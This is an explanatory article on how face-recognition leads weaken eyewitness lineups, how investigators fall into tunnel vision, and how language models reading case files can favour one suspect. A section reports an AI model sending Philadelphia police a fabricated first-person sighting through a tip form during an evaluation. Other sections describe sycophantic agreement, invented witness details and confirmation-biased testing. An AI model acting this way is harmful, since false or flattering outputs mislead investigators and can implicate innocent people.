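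### How a face search weakens the test

Most of these rules stop police from pushing a witness towards the suspect, but they do not stop a witness from picking an innocent man because he looks like the culprit. This can happen even when an officer runs a double-blind lineup with perfect instructions.

How strongly a witness's lineup pick counts as evidence depends on how often witnesses would pick the suspect if he were innocent, and that depends on how police found him. If a false fingerprint match led police to him, as in the Mayfield case, a witness who also picked him would be making a second, unrelated mistake. If a false face match led police to him, his resemblance to the culprit can explain both the match and the witness's pick.

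This problem predates face search software. Fitzgerald groups face searches with composite sketches and chance encounters in the street, all of which lead police to people because of their looks. Thomas Haynesworth became a suspect after a victim identified him on the street. Four more victims then picked him from lineups, but he was innocent. A face search makes such errors easier to produce because it looks through far more people than a victim could pass on the street.

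Sometimes the person who views the lineup has no memory of the culprit. Fitzgerald notes that the security guard who picked Robert Williams had not witnessed the theft. Such a viewer can compare the photos only with a picture or a description, so the choice is at best another examiner's opinion.

### What happened when researchers put lookalikes in lineups

Argueta and colleagues ran the first experiment on how gallery size affects a later lineup. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and used police booking photos of Black men. Eight men served as the "culprits", and each student saw lineups for six of them.

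Each student learned a culprit's face by holding one photo of him and sorting eight others into two piles, four of the same man and four of other people. Students had to sort the photos correctly before they could continue, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six lineup photos one at a time, with instructions adapted from those that police in Portland, Oregon, use.

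Some lineups contained a different photo of the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the top-ranked lookalike from a face search of a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Each culprit's five fillers were the same in every lineup. The researchers had chosen fillers who moderately resembled him, taking the 21st to 25th most similar faces from the gallery of 5,000.

| Person in the suspect's place | Lineups | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
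|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Top lookalike from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Top lookalike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Top lookalike from about 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students picked the lookalikes from the two smaller galleries only slightly more often than the average filler, whom they picked about 6% or 7% of the time. They picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the average filler beside him. His face was also much more similar to the culprit's by the algorithm's measure, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.18 for the lookalike from the smallest gallery.

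The likelihood ratio of a pick is the culprit's pick rate, 54.9%, divided by the lookalike's. It is about 6.7 for the gallery of 500, 6.3 for 5,000 and 2.7 for 24,000. If witnesses could not tell the lookalike from the culprit, they would pick both men equally often, so the ratio would be 1 and a pick would have no value as evidence.

The ratio of 2.7 is a rough estimate. It is based on 21 picks in 104 lineups, and allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 2 and 4. Different students saw the largest gallery's lookalikes and the real culprits, and two of the eight culprits were replaced between the two groups. These differences may have affected the result, because filler picks also rose for the largest gallery, when a closer lookalike should draw picks away from the fillers. That rise could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the second group of students,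 or the new faces, produced more picks of every kind.

One way to allow for this is to count only the students who picked someone. The lookalike got 20% of those picks for each of the smaller galleries and 32% for the largest, compared with 17% for an even split among six people. The effect is still there, but the difference is close to what chance might produce.

The paper also reports slightly different accuracy figures in two places, such as 53.9% and 54.9% for identifying the culprit. The differences amount to one or two lineups per condition and do not change the conclusion.

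Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a scale of 1 to 10, students who picked someone rated their confidence at 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the smallest, middle and largest galleries. The difference between the smallest and the largest was within the margin of error. These averages also include students who picked fillers, so they do not show how confident people were about the lookalike. Confidence was higher, at 7.5, when the culprit was in the lineup, so it gave some indication of whether the culprit was there.

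Police conditions differ from the experiment in ways that mostly make a witness more likely to pick the lookalike. The largest gallery in the experiment was about 2,000 times smaller than Michigan's, and larger galleries should contain closer lookalikes. Real witnesses may see a culprit for seconds and view a lineup weeks later, whereas the students studied clear photos and waited a minute. But a witness may also have seen the culprit move and heard him speak, which could help rule out a man who only resembles him in a photo. The experiment used eight target faces from one demographic group, so it cannot show how much the effect varies between people.

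### From a pick to a probability

A likelihood ratio has to be combined with the evidence police had before the lineup. The table does this for three starting points discussed earlier: the average listed candidate from the gallery of 10 million, the average suspect in the Houston lineups, and the strong first candidate in the example with a gallery of one million.

| Chance that the suspect is the culprit before the lineup | After a pick with a ratio of 6.7 | After a pick with a ratio of 2.7 |
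|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23% | 11% |
| 35% | 78% | 59% |
| 57% | 90% | 78% |

A detective who treats the candidate as an ordinary suspect is using something like the middle column. For a suspect from a face search, the last column is more accurate, though it may still understate the chance that he is innocent. In its first row, that chance is still 89% after a witness has picked him. This is why the advice to have evidence before a lineup matters so much. A witness's pick can be useful if other facts already implicate the suspect, but it means little if the only other evidence is the search result.

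A second witness who picks the same man adds less evidence than the first. Multiplying by 2.7 again would overstate the evidence, because that figure is an average over close and poor lookalikes. If the man is innocent, the first pick suggests that he closely resembles the culprit, so the next witness is more likely to pick him too. Haynesworth's case is an extreme example.

### Fillers who resemble the culprit

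Better fillers might restore some of the test's value. *The single lineup paradigm* (Oriet and Fitzgerald, 2017) reports that police most often choose fillers who look like the suspect. This does little to protect an innocent suspect who resembles the culprit. Suppose he has the culprit's eyes and jaw but a different nose. Fillers chosen to look like him will sometimes share his nose, which does not make them look like the culprit. He is then still the closest match to the culprit in the lineup.

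In the third experiment, 356 adults watched a ten-second video of a man and then viewed a lineup that included either that man, the culprit, or an innocent suspect who looked like him. When the fillers resembled the innocent suspect, increasing the resemblance reduced false picks of him only from 26% to 21%, a difference that could have been chance. When the fillers resembled the culprit, increasing the resemblance reduced false picks of the innocent suspect from 35% to 8%, but it also reduced correct picks of the culprit from 77% to 60%.

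These results give likelihood ratios of about 3 when the fillers resembled the suspect, whether closely or not, and 7.5 when they closely resembled the culprit. The ratios of about 3 are near the 2.7 from Argueta and colleagues, although the two teams found their lookalikes in different ways. Oriet and Fitzgerald's experiment used only three pairs of lookalikes, and the advantage of matching fillers to the culprit was no longer statistically clear when they analyzed the results pair by pair.

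Police usually cannot match fillers to a culprit whose appearance they know only from a description. After a face search, they can match fillers to the culprit at least roughly, because they have the probe image. They could look for fillers among people who resemble the probe and could not have committed the crime, such as people in prison at the time. A blurry probe image would make this harder. The fillers would also have to be closer matches than those in the Notre Dame experiment, where the researchers skipped the 20 most similar faces.

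### Indiana's rule and the bills in Florida

Indiana law turns the advice on evidence-based suspicion into a rule for face searches. Before a lineup, Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) requires "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology", that supports a belief in the suspect's guilt. Argueta and colleagues date the law to 2026, but the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) lists its effective date as July 1, 2025.

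The same act requires police to tell witnesses that the culprit may be absent, to choose fillers who fit the witness's description, and to record the witness's confidence. Sanford (2025) points out in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* that the act does not require double-blind lineups.

The Indiana rule would probably have prevented several of the known wrongful arrests, in which police went straight from a search result to a lineup. Its weak point is the phrase "other evidence", which the section does not define. A detective might argue that an examiner's agreement counts, or his own opinion that the two faces match, but both rest on the resemblance that the software found.

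The Florida Senate bill *SB 1202* (2026) would have been stricter on this point, requiring both a basis for suspicion "independent of the use of facial recognition technology" and a recent photo that resembled the suspect at the time of the crime. The photo requirement would have mattered in Porcha Woodruff's case, where Detroit police put an old driver's license photo in the lineup although a newer one existed. The bill died in committee on March 13, 2026, according to the Florida Senate, and the House version died the same day, according to LobbyTools' *HB 875 Eyewitness Identification* (2026).

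Rules can also apply after the lineup. Fitzgerald quotes draft guidance that tells agencies not to rely solely on an eyewitness to corroborate a lead. The guidance comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes standards for face comparison. Detroit's policy on warrants takes the same approach. But such a rule still lets police hold the lineup first. Police can properly test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, so a lineup based on a search result alone uses up a test that would have been more informative later.

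### When a lineup can still be a check

Police can fairly reply that a lineup may clear an innocent suspect. In the Notre Dame experiment, students did not pick the closest lookalikes in about 80% of lineups. Without a lineup, police might pursue a suspect whom the witness would have rejected.

Investigators have good reason to take negative lineup results seriously. In the experiment, students picked a filler about 2.9 times as often when the suspect was the closest lookalike as when he was the culprit. A filler pick was therefore about as strong a sign of innocence as a pick of the suspect was of guilt. Picking nobody was a much weaker sign of innocence, because students did so in 38% of lineups with the closest lookalike and 30% of those with the culprit. Detectives who treat a pick of the suspect as confirmation but blame a filler pick on bad memory will build cases against innocent people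 even if every lineup is fair.

A witness's pick can also add real support if police already have independent evidence, such as phone records that place the suspect at the scene. The pick is stronger evidence when the witness saw the culprit well and has not seen the surveillance picture.

Witnesses may also remember details that the software never used, such as the culprit's height, accent or hand tattoo. A detective who asks about these before showing any photos can check the answers against the candidate. A clear mismatch can rule him out, even if the witness would have mistaken his face for the culprit's.

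## How investigators settle on one suspect too early

A mismatch between a suspect and a witness's description protects an innocent person only if investigators take it seriously. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Schiedam, in the Netherlands, where a man attacked two children in a park in June 2000 and killed one of them. The survivor gave a detailed description of the attacker that did not fit Kees B., whom police suspected because he had made sexual advances to another boy in the same park. Data from a tachograph, a device that logs a vehicle's journeys, also showed that he could not have arrived in time. A court convicted him anyway, and he spent years in prison before another man confessed and DNA confirmed that man's guilt.

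In *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, Findley and Scott (2006) saw tunnel vision of this kind in almost all of the 170 or so convictions that DNA tests had overturned in the previous 15 years. They attribute it to people's difficulty keeping an open mind, the pressures of police and prosecutors' jobs, which make this harder, and some legal rules and training that actively encourage it.

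Police who arrest the right person have usually concentrated on one suspect too, so overturned convictions can't show how much harm the narrow focus did. Researchers can measure that harm in experiments by giving all participants the same evidence and changing only what participants believe beforehand.

### One door, two readings

Suppose a thief takes cash from a shop at night and leaves the back door closed and undamaged. A detective with no suspect considers that the thief may have had a key or picked the lock, or that an employee may have forgotten to lock up. She asks the owner for a list of everyone with a key.

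Now suppose a face search has returned a man who once worked for a locksmith. The detective now takes the same door as a sign that the thief could pick locks, calls the man's former employer instead of asking about keys, and writes in the file that the entry was "consistent with the suspect's skills". The search result has changed how the detective interprets the door, where the detective looks next and what a later reader of the file will learn.

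She could test her reading by asking how often the door would be undamaged if someone else were the thief. If it would be undamaged 80% of the time with this man as the thief and 40% of the time with other thieves, the likelihood ratio would be 2, which is weak evidence against him. A broken door would then have counted in his favor, with a ratio of 20/60, or one third. If she would have dismissed a broken door by saying he was in a hurry, she can't count the undamaged one against him.

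In research by the psychologist Karl Ask, Swedish police officers interpreted a locked door in opposite ways. Those who had heard about threatening phone calls thought a woman had locked her apartment to keep the killer out, while those who had heard that she was jealous thought the locked door showed she was the killer.

### Experiments with an early suspect

Psychologists call the underlying habit **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for, believe and remember whatever supports a view one already holds. Barbara O'Brien, a law professor at Michigan State University, tested whether simply naming a suspect triggers it. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post, describes the study design from a paper she wrote with Phoebe Ellsworth. People read a police file on a murder and had to say halfway through who they thought had done it. Almost all named the obvious suspect, and they still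 tended to favor their first choice after a stronger suspect appeared in the second half.

In *Prime Suspect* (2009), O'Brien compared students who named a suspect early with students who did not. Those who had named someone remembered more of the evidence against that person, read ambiguous evidence as more incriminating and chose more lines of inquiry aimed at them. Lenz and colleagues estimated the effect in her study at about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium.

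Professional investigators also judge evidence by whether it fits their existing theory. In *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, Ask and Granhag (2005) gave 50 Swedish investigators and 68 students a murder case with a female suspect. Some participants read that she had a motive, and others read that a man might have committed the murder instead. Students who read about the man were less inclined to see later information as evidence of her guilt, but the investigators thought that information pointed to her whichever version they had read.

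Two years later the same researchers gave 49 investigators the version with the motive, followed by a witness statement that either supported or contradicted her guilt. They rated the contradicting witness as less reliable and thought that witness had seen the events under worse conditions. In a 2008 experiment with 117 police trainees, some dismissed an unwelcome identification because the witness had stood ten meters away, while others accepted a welcome one, reasoning that anybody can see a face from that distance.

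Some of this skepticism is reasonable. If the other evidence against a suspect is strong, a witness who clears her is more likely to be mistaken than one who doesn't. But what a witness reports has no bearing on how well anyone can see from ten meters, so an investigator's theory should not affect their judgment of visibility at that distance. The trainees' views of DNA evidence shifted less than their views of witnesses and photographs, probably because a DNA result leaves less room for interpretation.

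### How separate findings drift into agreement

Dan Simon and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people judge a case by looking for an account in which everything fits. Each finding affects the verdict a person is leaning towards, which in turn affects how they see each finding. The same evidence can therefore seem mixed at the start and one-sided by the end.

Steve Charman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 89 American police officers with an average of 20 years' experience. The officers read about a homicide with either DNA or eyewitness evidence that incriminated the suspect, cleared him or did neither. They rated his guilt, then looked at an ambiguous alibi, facial composite, handwriting comparison and informant's tip. The more strongly officers believed he was guilty at the start, the more incriminating they found the later items, except for the alibi. FIU News, which is published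 by Charman's university, describes a "bias snowball effect".

The ambiguous items made officers more certain of guilt even when the first evidence had cleared the suspect. So a weak case against an innocent person can look stronger as investigators add ambiguous evidence to it.

In the United States, the "harmless error" doctrine lets an appeals court uphold a conviction despite a mistake at trial if it considers the remaining evidence strong enough. This reasoning is sound only if the mistake did not influence that evidence. For example, a false face match can affect how a detective interprets an alibi, and withdrawing the match doesn't undo that effect.

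Investigators can also miss evidence because they never look for it. Wastell and colleagues (2012) ran a simulated murder investigation with students and found that all the participants sought more information that fitted their chosen suspect, and that those who settled on someone early were less successful. In *Let's find the evidence*, Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers (2010) asked people to choose further investigations in a criminal case. The more serious the crime, the more people preferred steps that might incriminate the suspect, although O'Brien found no such effect in one of her experiments.

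A search that finds nothing is especially easy to overlook. In other experiments, people remembered the presence of fingerprints better than their absence, and relied on their presence more. According to the ACLU, the warrant application in Robert Dillon's case did not include the license plate search that found no trace of his vehicles.

### Pressure to name someone

Ideally, detectives would collect and analyze the evidence before turning to suspects. *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation* (Rossmo, 2021) explains that this often fails in major cases because many tips arrive before officers have interviewed all the witnesses or received the laboratory results, and detectives may turn to a suspect too soon. A face search can make this worse by supplying a name within minutes.

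Martin (2004) argues in *Lessons About Justice from the "Laboratory" of Wrongful Convictions* that the pressure to solve a crime encourages investigators to select evidence that fits their suspect. In *A Recipe for Bias*, O'Brien (2009) tested a related pressure that prosecutors face, which is to persuade others that a suspect is guilty. In two experiments, people read a homicide file after learning how their performance would be judged. Those who expected to be judged on how persuasively they argued against the suspect found the evidence against that suspect more convincing themselves. A detective who has to persuade a judge to sign a warrant is in a similar position, although the participants were not detectives or prosecutors.

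Experience doesn't reliably protect investigators from settling on a suspect too early. When Lenz and colleagues gave the Schiedam case to German police, those who had worked in criminal investigation rated the innocent man's guilt about nine points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had not. *The Making of an Expert Detective*, a thesis from Norway, concludes that expertise may help but that length of service alone does not predict sound judgement. In one comparison, experienced English detectives thought of more of the relevant explanations for a disappearance than novices did, while experienced Norwegian detectives did no better than Norwegian novices. England had a standard national training system for detectives and Norway did not, which may explain the difference.

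### When focusing on one suspect is sensible

Police cannot investigate everybody, so it makes sense to start with a likely suspect. Rossmo notes that most investigations are short, because the victim identifies the offender or patrol officers make an arrest. Looking more widely can also delay an investigation, as happened in one British case when a public appeal for information produced too many false leads.

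Not everyone favors the theory they start with. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports a test in which defense analysts weighed two explanations. About 66% used a balanced strategy, and only 19% relied on confirming evidence. The tasks were short and had no victim, deadline or suspect the analysts had chosen themselves, so the bias may be more common in real investigations.

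The argument from efficiency is strong when there is a good reason to suspect someone, such as when a victim names an attacker they have known for years. It is much weaker for a face search. In the earlier example with a gallery of 10 million people, the average listed candidate had a 4% chance of being the culprit. A detective who applies habits from cases with a known attacker to a face search will usually build a case against an innocent person.

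Focusing on one suspect can still be efficient if the detective starts with the checks most likely to clear that person. A call to Jalil Richardson's employer would have taken less time than two photo lineups. The focus does harm when the detective spends that time only on evidence that could make the suspect look guilty.

### Considering why the suspect might be innocent

Warnings about bias are not enough to prevent it, according to a 2022 research review by Neal and colleagues that Lenz and colleagues cite. O'Brien had more success when she asked some students who had already named a suspect to explain how that person could be innocent. Their later judgements were about as balanced as those of students who had not named anyone. Asking students to name two more suspects did not help, perhaps because they could list other people without doubting their first choice.

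Lenz and colleagues ran a similar study with 293 current and future police officers. Some had to say who had attacked the children in the Schiedam case, and others had to reconstruct two versions of what might have happened. Everyone then received evidence that Kees B. could hardly have reached the park in time. Some listed how this evidence supported their first answer, and others listed how it contradicted that answer.

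The instructions made no difference to how guilty the officers thought the suspect was, with average ratings between 42 and 45 out of 100 in all four groups. But officers who had reconstructed events proposed more next steps aimed at finding out what happened, and those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could prove a theory wrong.

There may have been little bias to remove, since among the 159 officers whose answers clearly identified a likely suspect, more chose the surviving child than Kees B. Most of the improvement in proposed steps disappeared when the researchers counted only the 237 officers who had followed the instructions properly, although one would expect the method to work best for them. O'Brien's result is promising, but nobody has shown that the technique leads working detectives to the right suspect more often.

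### Tables that compare explanations

A table can make an investigator consider each finding under more than one explanation. Rassin (2018) tested this in *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool* with 45 police officers, prosecutors and judges. They rated how strongly each of 20 details incriminated the main suspect, then imagined that another person was guilty and rated the details again. Many details fitted both people about equally well, and the participants became less sure of the main suspect's guilt.

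That study had no control group, so some people might have changed their minds because they spent longer thinking about the case. Niccolson and Rassin's 2024 study of police officers did not reproduce the benefit. A lower guilt rating is also an improvement only if the suspect is innocent. To show that the table improves judgement, researchers would need to test it on guilty suspects too and check that it helps people distinguish them from innocent ones.

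The *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts, is a more elaborate version. The analyst lists the possible explanations and all the evidence, marks in a table how well each item fits each explanation, and removes items that fit every explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks whether that conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and notes which future findings would disprove it.

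In Richardson's case, a short table might look like this:

| Finding | Richardson sold the stolen car | A man who looks like him sold it |
|---|---|---|
| The face search returned Richardson | Fits | Fits |
| The buyer picked him from a lineup | Fits | Fits |
| The buyer's brother picked him too | Fits | Fits |
| Timesheets put him at work in another state | Hard to explain | Fits |

The table helps only because the rival explanation is specific. If the last column were headed "somebody else sold it", the match and the two picks would look like three strong reasons to reject that explanation. Marking an item "fits" also hides how much better it fits one explanation than another, which a likelihood ratio would show.

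Tests of Heuer's method have been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues) found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Those working for the defense gave more weight to evidence that undermined the child's statement than those working for the accuser's side did, and the method did not reduce this difference. The comparison group used Germany's standard approach, which also requires experts to test alternative explanations, so the study shows only that Heuer's table did not improve on that approach.

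Heuer's method can even do harm. Otzipka and Volbert cite studies in which people using it counted the same information twice, or their existing beliefs influenced how they filled in the table. A biased table may then look more objective than the hunch it is based on.

### A fresh reviewer

After the Schiedam case, Dutch police began bringing in outside investigators to challenge the team's theory. Salet and Terpstra (2014) studied 26 case files and interviewed 47 team leaders and reviewers. The reviews had practical effects but did not radically change the direction of any case. In another study, members of major crime teams reported that the reviewers generally agreed with the direction the team had taken. The teams may usually have been right, but the interviewees did not know whether the reforms had prevented wrongful convictions.

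A reviewer who hears the team's theory first may judge the evidence less independently. Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) gave 38 Dutch crime analysts two realistic cases and told some of them that the investigators held a plausible but unlikely theory. Those analysts were more likely than the others to adopt it, and analysts with an average of seven years' experience were as easily influenced as those with seven months'. Reviewers should read the evidence and write down their own explanations before learning whom the team suspects.

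Investigators may also benefit from a checklist. In a British test, officers who reviewed a closed murder case with a structured guide produced work that assessors rated 37% better, but they took about a third longer. With only 12 officers, the test could not show whether the guide itself helped or just slowed them down. Software that reads the whole file could do such a review faster, but a language model can also favor the first suspect it encounters.

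## How language models that read case files can favour one suspect

Detectives in several American police departments give whole case files to language models. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases*, published in January 2026, describes two products, Closure and Longeye. Anchorage, Alaska, has a five-year, $375,000 contract for Closure. Police in Redmond, Washington, and Wyomissing, Pennsylvania, use Longeye.

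Investigators upload jail calls, interviews, photos, old case files and data that social media companies hand over under warrants. The software transcribes the audio, labels the images and translates other languages, so a detective can search everything in one place. It also highlights text messages that seem important, which already involves some judgement.

After processing the evidence, Closure can also suggest alternative theories and suspects to detectives, which makes it a suspect-ranking tool. Axios gives no figures on how often those suspects turn out to have committed the crime.

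Aaron Zelinger, Closure's chief executive, told Axios that the tools find material for people to verify and that AI must require users to go back to the original evidence every time. That describes how people should use the product, but police departments also had rules for how officers should use face recognition results, and officers in Jacksonville Beach and Florence made arrests anyway.

Anchorage's police chief, Sean Case, said that looking at alternative theories and suspects helps detectives "tighten up loose ends" before trial. A detective might do this by finding out whether another suspect committed the crime. But a detective might only prepare an answer in case the defense brings up that suspect, and the tool would then strengthen the case against the person police already suspected.

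*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give language models within five years, many of which are already in trials. Several produce documents that later readers will use to judge a suspect, such as witness statements and the report that summarizes a case before a charging decision, though none of the tasks is to name a culprit. One task is to search a set of witness statements for passages that corroborate each other. If a tool were built only for that, someone else would have to find any contradictions.

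### How an answer can lean towards one person

Take an imaginary burglary at a pharmacy. The file has 400 documents, and the detective suspects Cole, a former employee.

A detective asks an AI assistant, "What links Cole to the burglary?" The assistant lists Cole's old key, his quarrel with the manager and a phone call he made nearby that evening. Every item may be accurate, but three other former employees also kept their keys. If the detective had asked "Who had a key that night?", the assistant would have listed all four people. Calder and colleagues warn that the wording of a prompt can skew the output, and that a court may ask whose version of events the resulting document tells.

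Next the detective types, "Cole's alibi looks weak to me. Do you agree?" Language models tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists conformity under social pressure among the human biases that other researchers have found in these models. Suppose an assistant agrees with 90% of correct theories and 80% of wrong ones. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so it is almost worthless as evidence, though the detective may take it for a second opinion.

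A file can also be too long for a model to read at once. Many systems therefore use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches the documents for passages that seem relevant to the question and gives only those to the model. A question about Cole will mostly retrieve passages that mention Cole. Suppose the alarm company's log shows that somebody entered the deputy manager's code at 2 a.m. The log doesn't contain Cole's name, so the model may never receive it, and the detective won't be able to tell from the answer that it is missing.

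If the detective asks for a theory of the case, the assistant might write that Cole lost his job in March, fell behind on his rent and got in with the alarm code he remembered. But the manager changed the code in April, and nothing in the file suggests that Cole knew the new one. A reader can miss a gap like this in a well-written story. A face search at least returns a score, which can be low, but a model can write equally smooth prose whether the evidence is strong or there is none.

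A language model can also count the same evidence more than once when several documents repeat it. Suppose a neighbour tells an officer that she saw a man who looked like Cole. The officer's notes go into an incident report, then a briefing and then a draft warrant application, so the assistant finds the sighting in four documents and reports that "multiple sources" place Cole at the scene. If the odds were 20 to 1 against Cole being the burglar and the sighting has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises the probability that he is the burglar from about 5% to 13%. Four independent sightings of the same strength would multiply the odds by 81 and raise the probability to 80%, but here the other three documents only repeat the officer's notes.

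Calder and colleagues point out that officers at the same incident often write similar statements, and that a language model rewriting those statements could make them nearly identical. A defense lawyer could then suggest that the officers had colluded, even if each had honestly described what they saw.

Finally, the assistant may report things that nobody said. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tested a tool called ADA that drafts witness statements from interviews. One draft described a woman as "of average height and brown hair", although the interview contained no description of her. A description this vague could fit many suspects, and a detective who already had one of them in mind might count it as evidence.

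Attributing a real remark to the wrong speaker can do even more damage. If the detective interviewing Cole mentions that the burglar came in through the skylight, and the transcript gives the remark to Cole, Cole will seem to know something that only the burglar and the police could know. Some transcription systems use a language model to correct such mistakes, but Calder and colleagues cite research in which a model not trained for the task added new errors.

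Police have already relied on an error of this kind, though not in a decision about a suspect. In 2025 the authorities banned fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in England, partly on the basis of inaccurate police intelligence. The chief constable of West Midlands Police later wrote that an erroneous result about a match between West Ham and Maccabi had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force had previously believed that its staff found the match only through Google. As in Kimberlee Williams's case, the people relying on the information did not know where it came from.

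### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the police false information about a murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, and had a form for tips about a killing.

The model filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and naming a street that appeared on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model had seen nobody, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description of the culprit.

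The tip did no known harm to the investigation. The model gave no name or contact details (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*), and the tip was marked as spam in the site's records, so it never reached homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

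Anthropic described the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company explains most of the behavior in that report as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because the instructions told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model was apparently producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

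The model had no case file, nobody had asked it who committed the murder, and it accused no one. The incident is therefore not evidence of how often a case-file assistant would name the wrong person. A single incident also can't provide an error rate.

The example shows that a model can produce a plausible but baseless first-person witness account, even when the task doesn't require deception. People who fill in tip forms often say they saw someone who matched a description, and the model wrote what such forms usually contain. Summaries of murder cases usually include a motive, so an assistant could make one up in the same way if the file has none.

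If the tip had reached a detective, it might have looked like an independent sighting, especially if police already suspected someone who lived near that street. A case-file assistant would have found it among the other tips, and nothing in the wording would have shown that the witness did not exist.

### How often models try to prove themselves wrong

An assistant can also mislead a detective without inventing anything, by looking only for evidence that fits its first guess. Jhaveri and colleagues measured this habit, which in people contributes to tunnel vision, with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960.

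In Wason's version, the experimenter shows someone the numbers 2, 4, 6 and says that they fit a hidden rule. The person proposes other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. Many people guess that the numbers go up by two and try 8, 10, 12, which fits. They try 20, 22, 24, which also fits, and become more confident. But the rule is any three increasing numbers. They could discover their mistake by trying 1, 2, 9, which doesn't go up by two but still fits.

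A test is *confirming* if its numbers fit the current guess and *disconfirming* if they do not. Among Wason's 29 participants, those whose first announced rule was correct averaged 179 disconfirming tests per 100 confirming ones, compared with 24 per 100 for those whose first announced rule was wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a version with more varied rules. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four plausible rules, including the right one. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, tested three numbers and was told whether they fitted the right rule. The researchers ran 80 games with each of 11 setups. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering in six setups and answered directly in the other five. Three Qwen3 models appeared in both groups.

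All 11 favored confirming tests, running 14 to 72 disconfirming tests for every 100 confirming ones. Success rates ranged from 6% of games for the smallest model answering directly to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Setups with more disconfirming tests generally found the rule more often.

The researchers then tried instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One, *Think-in-Opposites*, tells the model to choose a property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. After three increasing numbers, for example, it might try three decreasing ones. The table shows results for the six setups that wrote out their reasoning.

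| Model | Rule found, ordinary instructions | Disconfirming tests per 100 confirming | Rule found, Think-in-Opposites | Disconfirming tests per 100 confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 15 | 36% | 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 19 | 48% | 26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 14 | 61% | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 32 | 46% | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 36 | 59% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 66 | 78% | 75 |

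A second instruction, *Dual-Goal*, tells the model to find two rules at once, one for sets labelled "DAX" and one for sets labelled "MED". The MED sets are those that break the hidden rule, so the task now calls for exploring them. Across the two instructions, the average success rate of these six setups rose from 42% to 56%.

The setups that answered directly gained much less. Think-in-Opposites raised their average success from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. An instruction that helps one model may therefore harm another, so a vendor who changes the model behind an assistant would have to retest the instruction.

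When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its disconfirming tests fell from 50 to 14 for every 100 confirming ones. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. So a detective can't assume that an assistant has considered how its theory might be wrong just because it has reasoned at length.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reducing bias. QwQ-32B found the rule nine percentage points more often with Think-in-Opposites, although its mix of tests hardly changed. Part of that gain may be due to chance, since there were only 80 games, or the instruction may have helped in some other way.

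Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train models to do this without being asked. They recorded 72,000 test moves from training games played under Think-in-Opposites, then trained models to make the same moves when given only the ordinary instructions. The biggest improvement came when the smallest model was trained on a larger model's moves. Its success rate almost tripled, and its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests more than doubled.

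The training partly carried over to other tasks. In one, the model had to work out which objects switched on a machine. The trained models did better than the originals, but not as well as models given the Think-in-Opposites instruction for that task. In another, the researchers told models when their answers to hard mathematics problems were wrong and let them try again. Training raised the smallest model's final accuracy on one set of problems from 33% to 60%. The 32B model's gains were so small that they could be due to chance.

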